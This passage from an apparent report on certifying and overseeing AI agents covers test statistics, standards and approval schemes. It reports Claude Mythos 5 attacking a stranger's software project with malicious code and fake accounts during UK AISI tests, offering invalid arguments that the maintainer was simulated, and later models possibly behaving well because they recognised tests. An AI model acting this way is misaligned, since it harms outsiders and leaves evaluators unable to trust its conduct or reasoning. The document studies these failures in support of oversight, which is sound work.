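An outside certifier also needs rules on which remedies to accept. A certification scheme sets these rules, along with the requirements, the evidence needed, how long a certificate lasts and which changes end it. SC 42 is developing ISO/IEC 42007, a "high-level framework and guidance" for people who design conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. Portail Qualité still listed it as in development in July 2026.

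The project could fill a gap left by ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems. A scheme for AI systems could certify the purchasing agent itself. The certificate might name a model version, a list of tools and a spending limit, and lapse when any of them changed.

ISO/IEC 42007 is guidance for scheme designers, so one scheme might require new tests after every model update, while another accepted the supplier's word that nothing important had changed. A buyer would have to read the rules of the particular scheme to find out which applies. For the AI Act, JTC 21 is drafting its own framework for conformity assessment, prEN 18285.

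ISO/IEC 26741, the proposal for describing an AI system as an object of conformity assessment, may be more important for agents. A scheme cannot specify which changes end a certificate until it lists the parts the certificate covers. If the description covers the model but omits memory and permissions, an agent could keep its certificate even if its spending limit rose from €5,000 to €50,000.

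## Testing behaviour over many steps

A description of an agent's parts establishes what an assessor should test, but not how. The usual test of a language model is a long list of questions with an answer key. The purchasing agent's model might pick the best of three quotes 99 times in 100 on such a test, but the furniture maker would still not know how often the agent gets a whole purchase right. The test question already contains the three quotes, while on the job the agent has to find the suppliers, notice that one of them prices its hinges per hundred, keep track of this for three days and stop once it has ordered.

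### The arithmetic of long jobs

If a job has n independent steps and each succeeds with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability p^n. At p = 0.99, a 10-step job succeeds about 90% of the time and a 100-step job only about 37%. Raising p to 0.999 brings the 100-step job up to about 90%. On a 200-question test of single answers, the difference between 99% and 99.9% looks trivial, at about two errors versus none.

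Steps in a real job affect each other, and agents repair some of their errors. If an agent misspells a supplier's name and its search finds nothing, the empty result gives it a reason to try again. An agent that goes wrong at 1% of steps would complete about 37% of 100-step jobs if it repaired none of its errors, and about 61% if it repaired half of them in time.

Agents also repeat errors. Once the purchasing agent has saved a misread price, it will use the wrong figure in every later comparison. Repeated errors cluster in a few jobs, which makes the per-step score almost useless for predicting results. For example, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right over many 100-step jobs will succeed at 99% of them if all its errors fall in one job out of every hundred, but at none if every job contains exactly one unrepaired error. An assessor therefore has to run whole jobs to measure how often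 the agent succeeds.

### How many runs are enough

One successful run is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will almost certainly complete a job at least once in eight independent attempts, but it will succeed in all eight only about 43% of the time (0.9^8 ≈ 0.43). Researchers call the first probability pass@8 and the second pass^8. Pass@8 suits work in which someone can check the attempts and discard the bad ones, such as writing a short program with automatic tests. A company that uses an agent to buy hinges needs pass^8, because it cannot discard an order that a supplier has already shipped.

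The 43% also depends on the agent's failures being random. Another agent might handle nine kinds of order perfectly and always fail at the tenth. Its average would also be 90%, but the furniture maker could leave the tenth kind to the purchasing manager. To tell these two agents apart, a laboratory has to run the same jobs several times.

If an agent completes 300 runs without a failure, a laboratory can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 1%, because an agent that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing all 300. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. It puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n runs without a failure. A single failure in the 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

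If the furniture maker places 2,500 orders a year, an agent that passed 300 trials without an error could still get 25 of them wrong. Lowering the limit on the error rate to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 perfect trials, and one person would need more than four years to check them at 15 minutes each. The Princeton researchers wanted agents in critical infrastructure to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, which would take between 3,000 and 300,000 perfect trials to show.

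These limits hold only if the trials resemble the real work. Three hundred runs of the same ten orders provide evidence mainly about those ten. But the furniture maker does not need such a low failure rate for everything, since the ordering tool's €5,000 limit caps the cost of many of the failures the trials would miss.

### How reliable benchmark figures are

METR's time horizons express an agent's ability as the length of task it can complete. They come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems, and depend partly on how long people need for each task. METR used the average time of the people who succeeded and treated it as exact. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a forum post from late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included.

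The trend's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Suppose a standard required extra checks for agents with a horizon above eight hours. With an error of that size, an agent measured at eight hours might have a true horizon anywhere from three and a half to eighteen hours. Comparing two agents on the same tasks is safer, because an error in the human times affects both. METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test and that could change even the doubling time.

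### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

Counting failures works only if the assessor knows what to count. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. Each agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off some safety filters. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI ran this challenge 122 times, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of those 10 runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deployed in June and which AISI ran 43 times.

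In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's public software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). An assessor who checked only whether the agent had retrieved the data would have missed the attack. Even an assessor who looked for such actions could have missed them with too few runs, because at a rate of nine in 43, five runs of Mythos 5 would include none about 31% of the time.

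AISI then investigated why the model had done this. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the run from just before the model submitted the malicious code. In long jobs, the scaffold periodically summarises the earlier work, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers added up to 16 statements to the summary, to the effect that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access supplied the results of its tool calls.

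With all 16 statements in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four statements were enough for it to say, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Such an instruction might work better in practice, because users normally put it in the prompt, not in a summary.

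This is strong evidence against relying on single answers. Mythos 5 would have scored well on a questionnaire about harming strangers, at least once it had the facts. Six of the seven models in the comparison showed the same gap between answers and actions. The gap depended partly on the question, and it remained clear in only three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

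Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers catalogued 15 types of invalid argument, all of which supported a conclusion that let the model continue. They suspect the cause was training that rewarded models for completing tasks, but they had no access to the training and call their evidence indirect. Whatever the cause, an assessor cannot accept an agent's reasoning as proof that an action was harmless.

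To find out whether the July attack was a fluke, AISI also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and gave them to eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each run began with a summary of failed attempts, so the legitimate routes already looked blocked.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
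| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 has the same score as Opus 5.5 but deserves less trust. It mostly refrained from attacking because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack where one was easier. Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs, which by the rule of three puts its attack rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. That bound is too low, because the runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and attempts at the same scenario are not independent.

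The rates come from cybersecurity challenges run with the safety filters off. They do not show how these models would behave in other tasks, such as buying hinges, or how often the filters would have stopped them.

### Models that recognise a test

A simulated test can overstate the danger a model poses, because a model that takes its surroundings for a simulation may do things it would not do to real people. The test can also understate the danger if the model suspects that someone is testing its conduct and behaves better than usual.

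Järviniemi and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for suspicions that tool results were fabricated or that the models' conduct was being tested. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the others. The researchers therefore left Astra out of their main analysis of the July incident and warn that its 32% result is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a conduct test in only 2% of runs, but identified the purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards.

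Anthropic's later models said much more often that they suspected a test, and they also attacked far less. The researchers cannot tell how much of the drop in attacks comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). More runs of the same simulation would not settle the question, because the model could recognise every run.

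Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation, because models can believe the same thing in real use. Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated, and OpenAI found signs of such beliefs in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, a figure that Järviniemi and colleagues cite. Passing a test is still weak evidence of good behaviour if the model can recognise that it is being tested.

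Tests before release can also find problems while they are still harmless. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports tests of Astra before its public release. AISI found more unsanctioned attacks than in earlier OpenAI models, and no real developer received a malicious file. A company that relied only on monitoring after release would not have discovered this behaviour until it had affected a real developer.

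A laboratory can make a test harder for the agent to recognise by using records of real work. The furniture maker could give its agent last year's mailbox, including the typing errors. But once the agent sends a message that nobody sent last year, the laboratory has to invent the supplier's reply, and an implausible reply could reveal the test.

### What a test standard must fix

Two laboratories could test the same agent carefully and report very different failure rates. To make their results comparable, a standard would have to specify at least the environment, the tools, the number of runs, the grading and what each laboratory must disclose.

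The environment includes every service the agent can reach, and the laboratory should verify which of these services are real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the evaluation partner had connected the models to the internet by mistake.

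The tools and the scaffold's settings both matter. AISI ran its 100 scenarios without letting the scaffold condense earlier work, and Opus 4.8 ran out of space in 153 of its 200 runs. It might have attacked more often if it had been able to continue. A standard should also state whether the safety filters are on, because tests without them show what the model will attempt, while tests with them show what a customer's product will do. The furniture maker mainly needs results with the filters on and the permissions it intends to grant.

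A standard could set the number of runs according to how much harm a failure could cause. Thirty runs without a failure indicate a failure rate below about 10%, which may be enough for an agent that drafts emails for a person to send. An agent that places orders needs hundreds of runs. The standard should also specify how many different jobs to test and how many times to repeat each one. Otherwise, a laboratory could meet a 300-run requirement by repeating one easy order.

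Grading has to cover side effects as well as the result. The purchasing agent might deliver 2,000 good hinges on time after writing to 40 firms and telling one supplier what another had quoted. The grader must inspect the outbox and the order book as well as the delivery to notice this. AISI graded behaviour in five stages, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code, which is more informative than a pass or fail. Opus 5 sorted the results, but it also ran the simulations and was one of the eight models under test, so a standard might reasonably require people, or a different model, to check a sample.

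A laboratory should disclose the agent's version, the settings, every run (including abandoned ones) and any results it left out. AISI's account of why it excluded Astra is a good example. But the trial jobs should stay partly secret, because a supplier that knew them could tune its agent to pass. A standard can publish the method for writing the jobs and let each laboratory write new ones. Laboratories can use the same method again when an update makes a retest necessary.

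### ISO/IEC 42119 and NIST's guidance

The most closely related international document is ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of testing AI systems that ISO (2025) published in November. A joint working group of SC 42 and SC 7, the software engineering committee, developed it. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), from the certification company SGS, describes it as the first milestone in a series on testing AI. Part 3, on verification and validation analysis, was still a draft in April 2026.

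Part 2 is a technical specification for applying ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an established series of software testing standards, to AI. Testers choose techniques based on a system's risks. If the furniture maker listed duplicate orders as a risk, a tester might delay a supplier's confirmation and see whether the agent ordered again.

Some of the older techniques suit only part of an agent. State-transition testing, for instance, lists the states a system can be in and checks the moves between them. It works well for the approval step in the ordering tool, where an order is waiting, approved or rejected, but badly for the model's choice of what to do next, because nobody can list every sequence of steps a purchase might involve.

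ISO's summary of Part 2 covers AI systems and their components in general and does not mention agents. A laboratory can use Part 2 to organise its work, but it would still need its own rules for how many runs to do and how to grade side effects.

NIST's main guidance on evaluation is the Measure function of its AI Risk Management Framework. It advises organisations to document their test data, metrics and tools, and to show that a system performs well in conditions similar to those of its use. It also advises them to record how far the results apply beyond the conditions tested, and to involve assessors who did not build the system. This advice is sensible for agents, and the part about conditions of use is already a reason not to test a purchasing agent with a questionnaire. But the framework does not say how many times to run a job or whether an agent that succeeds by harming an outsider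 has passed. NIST could answer such questions in the evaluations it has promised under its agent initiative.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Without a standard, developers decide for themselves what their tests prove. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model acting against its developer's intentions. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, according to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

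Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but removed nothing.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A rating of "low" is weak evidence if the method would produce the same rating when the risk was high. Confidence based on limited capabilities also won't last long when the length of task that agents can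 complete doubles every few months.

Anthropic withheld some examples from the public report, and these led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have learned this, which is a reason for outside review even when the reviewers see only documents.

For its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had more information than before because Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

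Anthropic's defenders can fairly say that both reviews supported its overall conclusion, and that a developer which admits the limits of its tests and lets outsiders examine them is doing more than any standard now requires. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that better access alone will not be enough, because companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or disprove, which leaves little to audit. It is also hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to do well on the tests.

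A claim about a purchasing agent can easily be put in a checkable form, unlike a claim about catastrophic risk. The company supplying the agent could state that a named version, with the filters on and a €5,000 spending limit, completed 300 different trial purchases, chose the wrong seller in four and wrote to no firm outside an agreed list. Another laboratory could then write 300 new trial purchases by the same method and check whether it got a similar result.

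## Human oversight and responsibility

A purchasing agent that passes 300 trial purchases will still make some mistakes in actual use, and most proposals for agents rely on people to catch them. Human oversight means the ways people monitor an AI system, approve or change its actions, and stop it. Timing matters a great deal, because someone who reviews an order before it goes out can prevent mistakes that a monthly report would reveal too late.

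### Approval, supervision and review

Approval before each action, often called "human in the loop", means that the agent proposes a step and waits for a person to accept, change or reject it. If the furniture maker applied this to every step, one hinge order might take 30 tool calls, most of them searches and emails, and the manager could buy the hinges in the time it took to approve them all. The furniture maker therefore requires approval only for orders above €5,000. The manager sees only the finished order, so he or she would not see that the agent had misread a quote two days earlier.

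Under "human on the loop" supervision, the agent carries on unless a person stops it. This works only if the person can notice a problem and react before the agent acts. A hinge purchase takes about three days, so a manager who reads a short summary each morning can stop a poor choice of supplier before the order goes out. The manager cannot stop an email in the same way, because the agent writes and sends it within seconds.

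In after-the-fact review, a person examines all or a sample of an agent's finished work. A review on the same day may still be in time to cancel an order. A monthly review is too late for that but better at finding patterns, such as an agent choosing slightly more expensive suppliers every week. Each of those orders may look reasonable alone, but together they may look wasteful over a year. No review can undo the disclosure of a confidential price to a competitor.

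The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), combines these forms into four levels. At the first and strictest level, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent asks before significant steps, such as any payment, and the person can take over at any time. At the third, it asks only when something fails or before critical steps, such as payments over a set amount. At the fourth, it never asks, though someone may audit its work later. The purchasing agent is at the third level because of its €5,000 limit. The level indicates when a person gets involved but not whether that person notices a problem.

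### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a larger company runs purchasing agents that take 1,000 actions a day, and 10 of these are harmful, such as ordering the wrong part or revealing a price. A reviewer needs 30 seconds for each action, so reviewing all 1,000 would take eight hours and 20 minutes without a break. Instead, the company uses software to rank the actions by risk, and the reviewer checks only the 50 riskiest, which takes 25 minutes.

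If these 50 include 8 of the 10 harmful actions and the reviewer detects three quarters of those, the reviewer stops 6 and misses 2. The other 2 never reach the reviewer, so 4 of the 10 still pass. In general, if there are H harmful actions, the ranking selects a share s of them, and the reviewer detects a share d of those selected, then the number that pass is H × (1 − s × d). In this example, that is 10 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.75) = 4.

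Reviewing everything with the same accuracy would let 2.5 harmful actions through on an average day, 1.5 fewer than the short review, but the company would pay for nearly eight more hours of work. Few people could stay that accurate all day, and if detection fell to 60%, the full review would also let 4 through. But the short review depends entirely on the ranking, because fifty actions chosen at random would contain a harmful one only about every other day.

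The company therefore has to measure selection, meaning the share of harmful actions that reach the reviewer. This is laborious, because the missed ones are among the 950 actions that nobody looked at. Someone who carefully checked 100 of those each day would find a harmful action on about one day in five.

The company can measure how often the reviewer catches bad actions by planting known bad ones in the queue and blocking them from taking effect. The estimate will still be rough, because a reviewer who catches 15 of 20 planted actions might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The company should also count false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly rejects one in ten of the 42 harmless actions in the queue, about four good orders a day will be late.

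Review time needs measuring too, because a reviewer can check a quantity in 30 seconds but cannot compare three quotes and a supplier's delivery record that quickly. At five minutes each, the 50 riskiest actions would take more than four hours to review. Waiting time also matters. If the reviewer works through the queue at four in the afternoon, an urgent order submitted at nine in the morning waits at least seven hours.

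Reversibility matters when review happens after an agent acts, because catching a harmful action no longer prevents it. If a reviewer catches 6 of 10 harmful actions and the company can undo only half of those 6, the harm from 7 remains. The figure to record is the share of actions the company can still undo at the time of review, which is lower than the share it could have undone immediately.

### How people supervise agents in practice

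Some of the best data on how people supervise agents in practice come from coding assistants. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic reported how people use its assistant Claude Code, which by default asks before it edits files or runs commands. New users let it take all actions without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

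These users seem to have moved from approving actions to supervising them as they got to know the product. That may be sensible for programmers, who can usually restore an earlier version of their code, but the furniture maker cannot undo a shipped order in the same way. The figures also do not measure whether the users interrupted the right actions.

Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of the assistant's permission requests. A careful reviewer of a good agent would approve most requests, so the high rate does not prove approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop examining them. In the example above, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all 1,000 actions and 84% of the riskiest 50.

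Besides fatigue, human overseers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. This bias is stronger when the system has been reliable. A manager who has approved 500 good orders has little reason to expect the next one to be bad. Improving an agent can therefore make its overseer worse at catching the errors that remain.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, measured how rarity affects detection by asking people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did.

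The last condition has the same rate of targets as the full stream of 1,000 actions, while 16% of the riskiest 50 are harmful. A good ranking might therefore both save time and keep the reviewer alert. The effect could easily differ in size for purchase orders, which people read and compare instead of scanning. It is still a good reason for a standard to require detection tests at the rate of harmful actions that the reviewer will meet at work, because a test in which half the orders are bad would overstate how well reviewers detect them.

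### Article 14 and the drafts behind it

Five official texts deal with these matters, and only one of them is law.

| Text | Status in late 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Law, applying to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems, with related duties on deployers |
| prEN 18229-3 | European draft standard | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | International draft guidance | Nobody |
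| Singapore's framework | Published guidance | Nobody |
| Australian addendum | Published guidance with "must" and "should" criteria | No private company; it is addressed to government agencies |

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), the overseers should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and interpret its outputs correctly. They should remain aware of automation bias, decide when not to use an output, and be able to override the system's decisions. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

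The Act divides this work between companies. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from a German engineering association, describes design and information duties for providers and operational duties for deployers. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The provider of the recruitment agent would build the button that withdraws an interview invitation and explain when to use it. The furniture maker, as the deployer, would choose someone who understands recruitment and has permission to press the button.

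Article 14 calls for oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context, but does not require approval before each action. The recruitment agent might therefore send interview dates by itself but wait for a person before rejecting anyone. The article also does not specify what share of mistakes overseers must catch. A provider could try to meet the provision on automation bias with an on-screen warning, which would make overseers aware of the problem without showing that they caught any more mistakes.

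The draft standard prEN 18229-3 goes further, at least in the topics it covers. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives its contents list, which includes a clause on testing for automation bias as well as one on awareness of it. The list divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. It has separate clauses on how quickly a person must react, on overload, and on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. The last clause would apply to an agent that sends an email in two seconds.

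The draft also lists four actions an overseer may need to take: disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it, and moving the system to a safe state. These are separate functions. With the recruitment agent, for example, a recruiter can disregard a ranking by not reading it and override it by moving an applicant up the list, but neither action withdraws a rejection email the agent has already sent.

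Another clause covers oversight that a provider leaves to its customers and limits the risk that may remain. This could be one of the most useful parts of the standard for small companies. Without such a limit, a provider could ship an agent with many known weaknesses and instruct customers in the manual to watch it carefully.

DIN says the document is mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. It published the English draft on 7 August 2026, and German readers could comment until 7 October. Until the European Commission cites the finished standard, providers have only interim advice, such as the human oversight guideline that Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), last revised in December 2025. That guideline refers readers to prEN 18229-1, which covered oversight at the time but now covers only logging.

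ISO/IEC 42105 is the international counterpart. ISO/IEC (2025) describes it as guidance on the human control and monitoring of AI systems, and says it extends the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200. The vote on the draft was due to close on 16 February 2026, according to ETUC, and Portail Qualité still listed the standard as under development in July.

Guidance can help a company plan its oversight, but it contains no requirements that an auditor could check. Nannini and colleagues object that ISO/IEC 42105 assumes separate outputs. This objection applies even to the purchasing agent, because the quote it misreads is an intermediate result that influences the order two days later.

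### Singapore's framework

Singapore's framework is the most practical of the five texts. Singapore launched it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.5 followed in May, after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework offers guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, and acknowledges that continuous oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale.

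IMDA recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical decision.
- Irreversible actions, such as deleting data for good or making a payment.
- Unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's job.
- Actions for which the user has asked to be consulted, such as purchases above a chosen amount.

IMDA counts sending communications as irreversible, so it would require the manager to approve every request for a quote, as would Berkeley's profile. The furniture maker could avoid this by letting the agent send, without approval, a fixed form with only a product code and a quantity, and requiring approval for anything else.

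Under the framework, an approval request should also be short, give the context and make the risk clear, without pages of raw logs. For a complex job, the reviewer might edit the agent's plan instead of just accepting or rejecting it. For a high-risk action, the company can require the reviewer to write down a reason before deciding. This would slow down reviewers who click without thinking, though a tired reviewer can still paste the same reason each time.

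Version 1.5 added measures for checking the reviewers. A company should track how often people reject or change the agent's actions, because a very low rate may suggest rubber-stamping. It should also track response times, because very quick approvals may indicate fatigue, and look for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from everyone else's.

These figures are easy to collect but ambiguous. A careful reviewer who detects three quarters of harmful actions still has nearly an even chance of rejecting nothing in a random batch of 100 from the stream of 1,000. Their record for that batch would then look the same as that of a reviewer who approves everything without checking. Planted harmful actions distinguish the two much faster. An override rate is more useful for noticing change, such as a fall from 12% to 2% while the agent and its work stay the same.

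IMDA also recommends that a system deny an action by default when nobody is available to approve it, and that the software enforce approval instead of the agent's instructions, which the agent may "forget". Companies should test the approval step before deployment by attempting forbidden actions. The furniture maker could do this in a few minutes by having the agent attempt an order for €5,001.

One of the framework's case studies shows how a company might divide work between people and an agent. Dayos, a business software company, scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The scores produced three tiers:

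| Share of requests | Examples | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent acts, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between programs | The agent diagnoses the fault, and an engineer approves the repair |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | The agent does not touch them |

The method is good because it considers reversibility and the practicality of review from the beginning. The scores are more doubtful. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset will not retrieve the files the impostor copied in the meantime. A fortnightly audit might find the mistake 13 days later. The case study gives savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rate, so it doesn't show that the arrangement works.

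Tencent's coding assistant, another of the framework's cases, asks for approval less often by letting some approvals last. Reading a file needs no approval. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for a project. A permanent approval could cover a later command that looks similar but does more. The assistant therefore asks again when a command seems suspicious, so the programmer relies partly on software to identify which commands need review.

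The assistant also explains complicated commands in plain language. This helps reviewers who could not read the commands on their own, but they then depend on the explanation. IMDA cautions that an agent's written reasoning may not accurately describe why it acted, and advises companies to use reviewers who know the subject well enough to judge the action itself.

### The Australian addendum

The Australian Government's addendum on agentic AI has stricter wording and separates the criteria that agencies "must" meet from those they "should" meet. The addendum would cover the purchasing agent if a government department used it, but not if the furniture maker did. A department could extend some of the criteria to its suppliers by contract.

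Criterion AGT.1.1, a "must", concerns accountability. An agency has to identify what each agent is responsible for and assign human accountability for the resulting decisions. The addendum suggests several ways of doing this:

- Define and document the actions and decisions that fall to each agent.
- Make a person accountable for an agent's behaviour and outcomes, even when it decides alone over many steps.
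- Do the same for the results of a group of agents.
- Keep records that allow reviewers and auditors to trace accountability back to the agent's actions.
- Settle accountability for data from outside systems, such as websites and other organisations' agents.

The agency must meet the criterion but has some choice about how, because the list begins with "This may include". The addendum also describes agents as having responsibilities, which could mislead. A department can assign a task to an agent but cannot discipline the agent or recover money from it, so a named official has to explain the agent's mistakes, such as ordering the wrong hinges.

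AGT.1.2, also a "must", requires oversight by a human in the loop or on the loop, and the agency should monitor the whole system, including other companies' tools. Review afterwards would not be enough by itself, so a department that only audited its purchasing agent every month would fail this criterion. The measures listed include real-time monitoring, human review at key stages, a way to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions, and a documented route for passing difficult decisions to a person.

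The Australian Government's mandatory criterion AGT.3.4 covers fail-safes. Agencies must specify how they will monitor and debug problems, and design the system to recover from them. The listed fail-safes are automatic rollbacks, redundant checks and alerts, all of which agencies must be able to audit. Agencies must also set minimum technical requirements for kill switches and connect these to operational controls.

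For the purchasing agent, a redundant check might be a separate program that compares each unit price with the last order. It would probably catch the confusion between a price per hinge and a price per hundred. An automatic rollback might cancel an order if the supplier's confirmation showed a different quantity, provided the supplier accepts cancellations. The manager would receive an alert about either event.

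The addendum lets each agency set its own minimum requirements for a kill switch. One agency might require the agent to stop within a second, while another allows an hour. Both would have set a requirement, so auditors can use the criterion to check an agency against its own rules but not to compare agencies.

Criterion AGT.3.6 recommends, but does not require, that agencies build safeguards into the decision logic so that agents cannot bypass approvals. An approval step that the agent can bypass gives little protection, so these safeguards deserve to be mandatory at least as much as a feedback loop does.

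The addendum also differs from Singapore's IMDA on explanations. It suggests documenting an agent's reasoning by prompting the model to "think step-by-step" and recording what it writes. IMDA is right to be more cautious, because Claude Mythos 5 often justified its attack with invalid arguments in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Written reasoning is worth keeping because it can contain clues, but an overseer should check it against the agent's tool calls.

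### The objection that oversight is only nominal

Critics of human oversight argue that it often protects the organisation more than anyone else. Suppose a purchasing manager at a furniture maker gets 300 approval requests a day from an AI agent and has about ten seconds for each. The manager approves a €40,000 order for the wrong hinges. The log records that a trained employee saw and approved the order, so both the furniture maker and the company that built the agent can blame the manager, although nobody could have reviewed the requests well at that pace.

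*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The official texts could make this problem worse if companies comply by merely naming a responsible person on a form.

A paper by AEPD (2025), Spain's data protection agency, examines several assumptions about human oversight, including that operators have the authority to decide, that they have suitable means to override the system, and that people and machines work better together. Any of these can be false in a particular office. For example, a manager who can reject orders but also has a daily target for orders processed may soon stop rejecting them.

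Defenders of oversight can reply that a company should first limit what the agent can do. A fixed cap of €5,000, for example, would block a €40,000 order before it reached a manager. Such permission limits do not depend on a reviewer staying alert, and they leave people fewer decisions to make. However, they cannot stop a mistaken €900 order that is within every limit.

Another option is to select more carefully which requests need a manager's approval. If the manager receives 20 requests instead of 300 and has three minutes for each, the approval means more. But the company has then decided that nobody will look at the other 280, and it should take responsibility for that decision rather than leave it with the manager, who never saw them.

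Automated monitors can do some of the oversight. In March 2026, Anthropic reported tests of a classifier, a model that can approve or block an agent's actions in Claude Code in place of a person. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

If those rates held for the 1,000 purchasing actions, the monitor would flag about 8 of the 10 harmful ones and 4 harmless ones. A person could review these 12 in six minutes. If that person again caught three-quarters of the harmful actions they reviewed, about 4 of the 10 would still pass, the same as in the 25-minute review. If the monitor instead blocked everything it flagged without human review, fewer than 2 would pass, but 4 good orders a day would also be blocked. In this example, adding a person after the monitor makes the process less safe, though it lets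 the good orders through.

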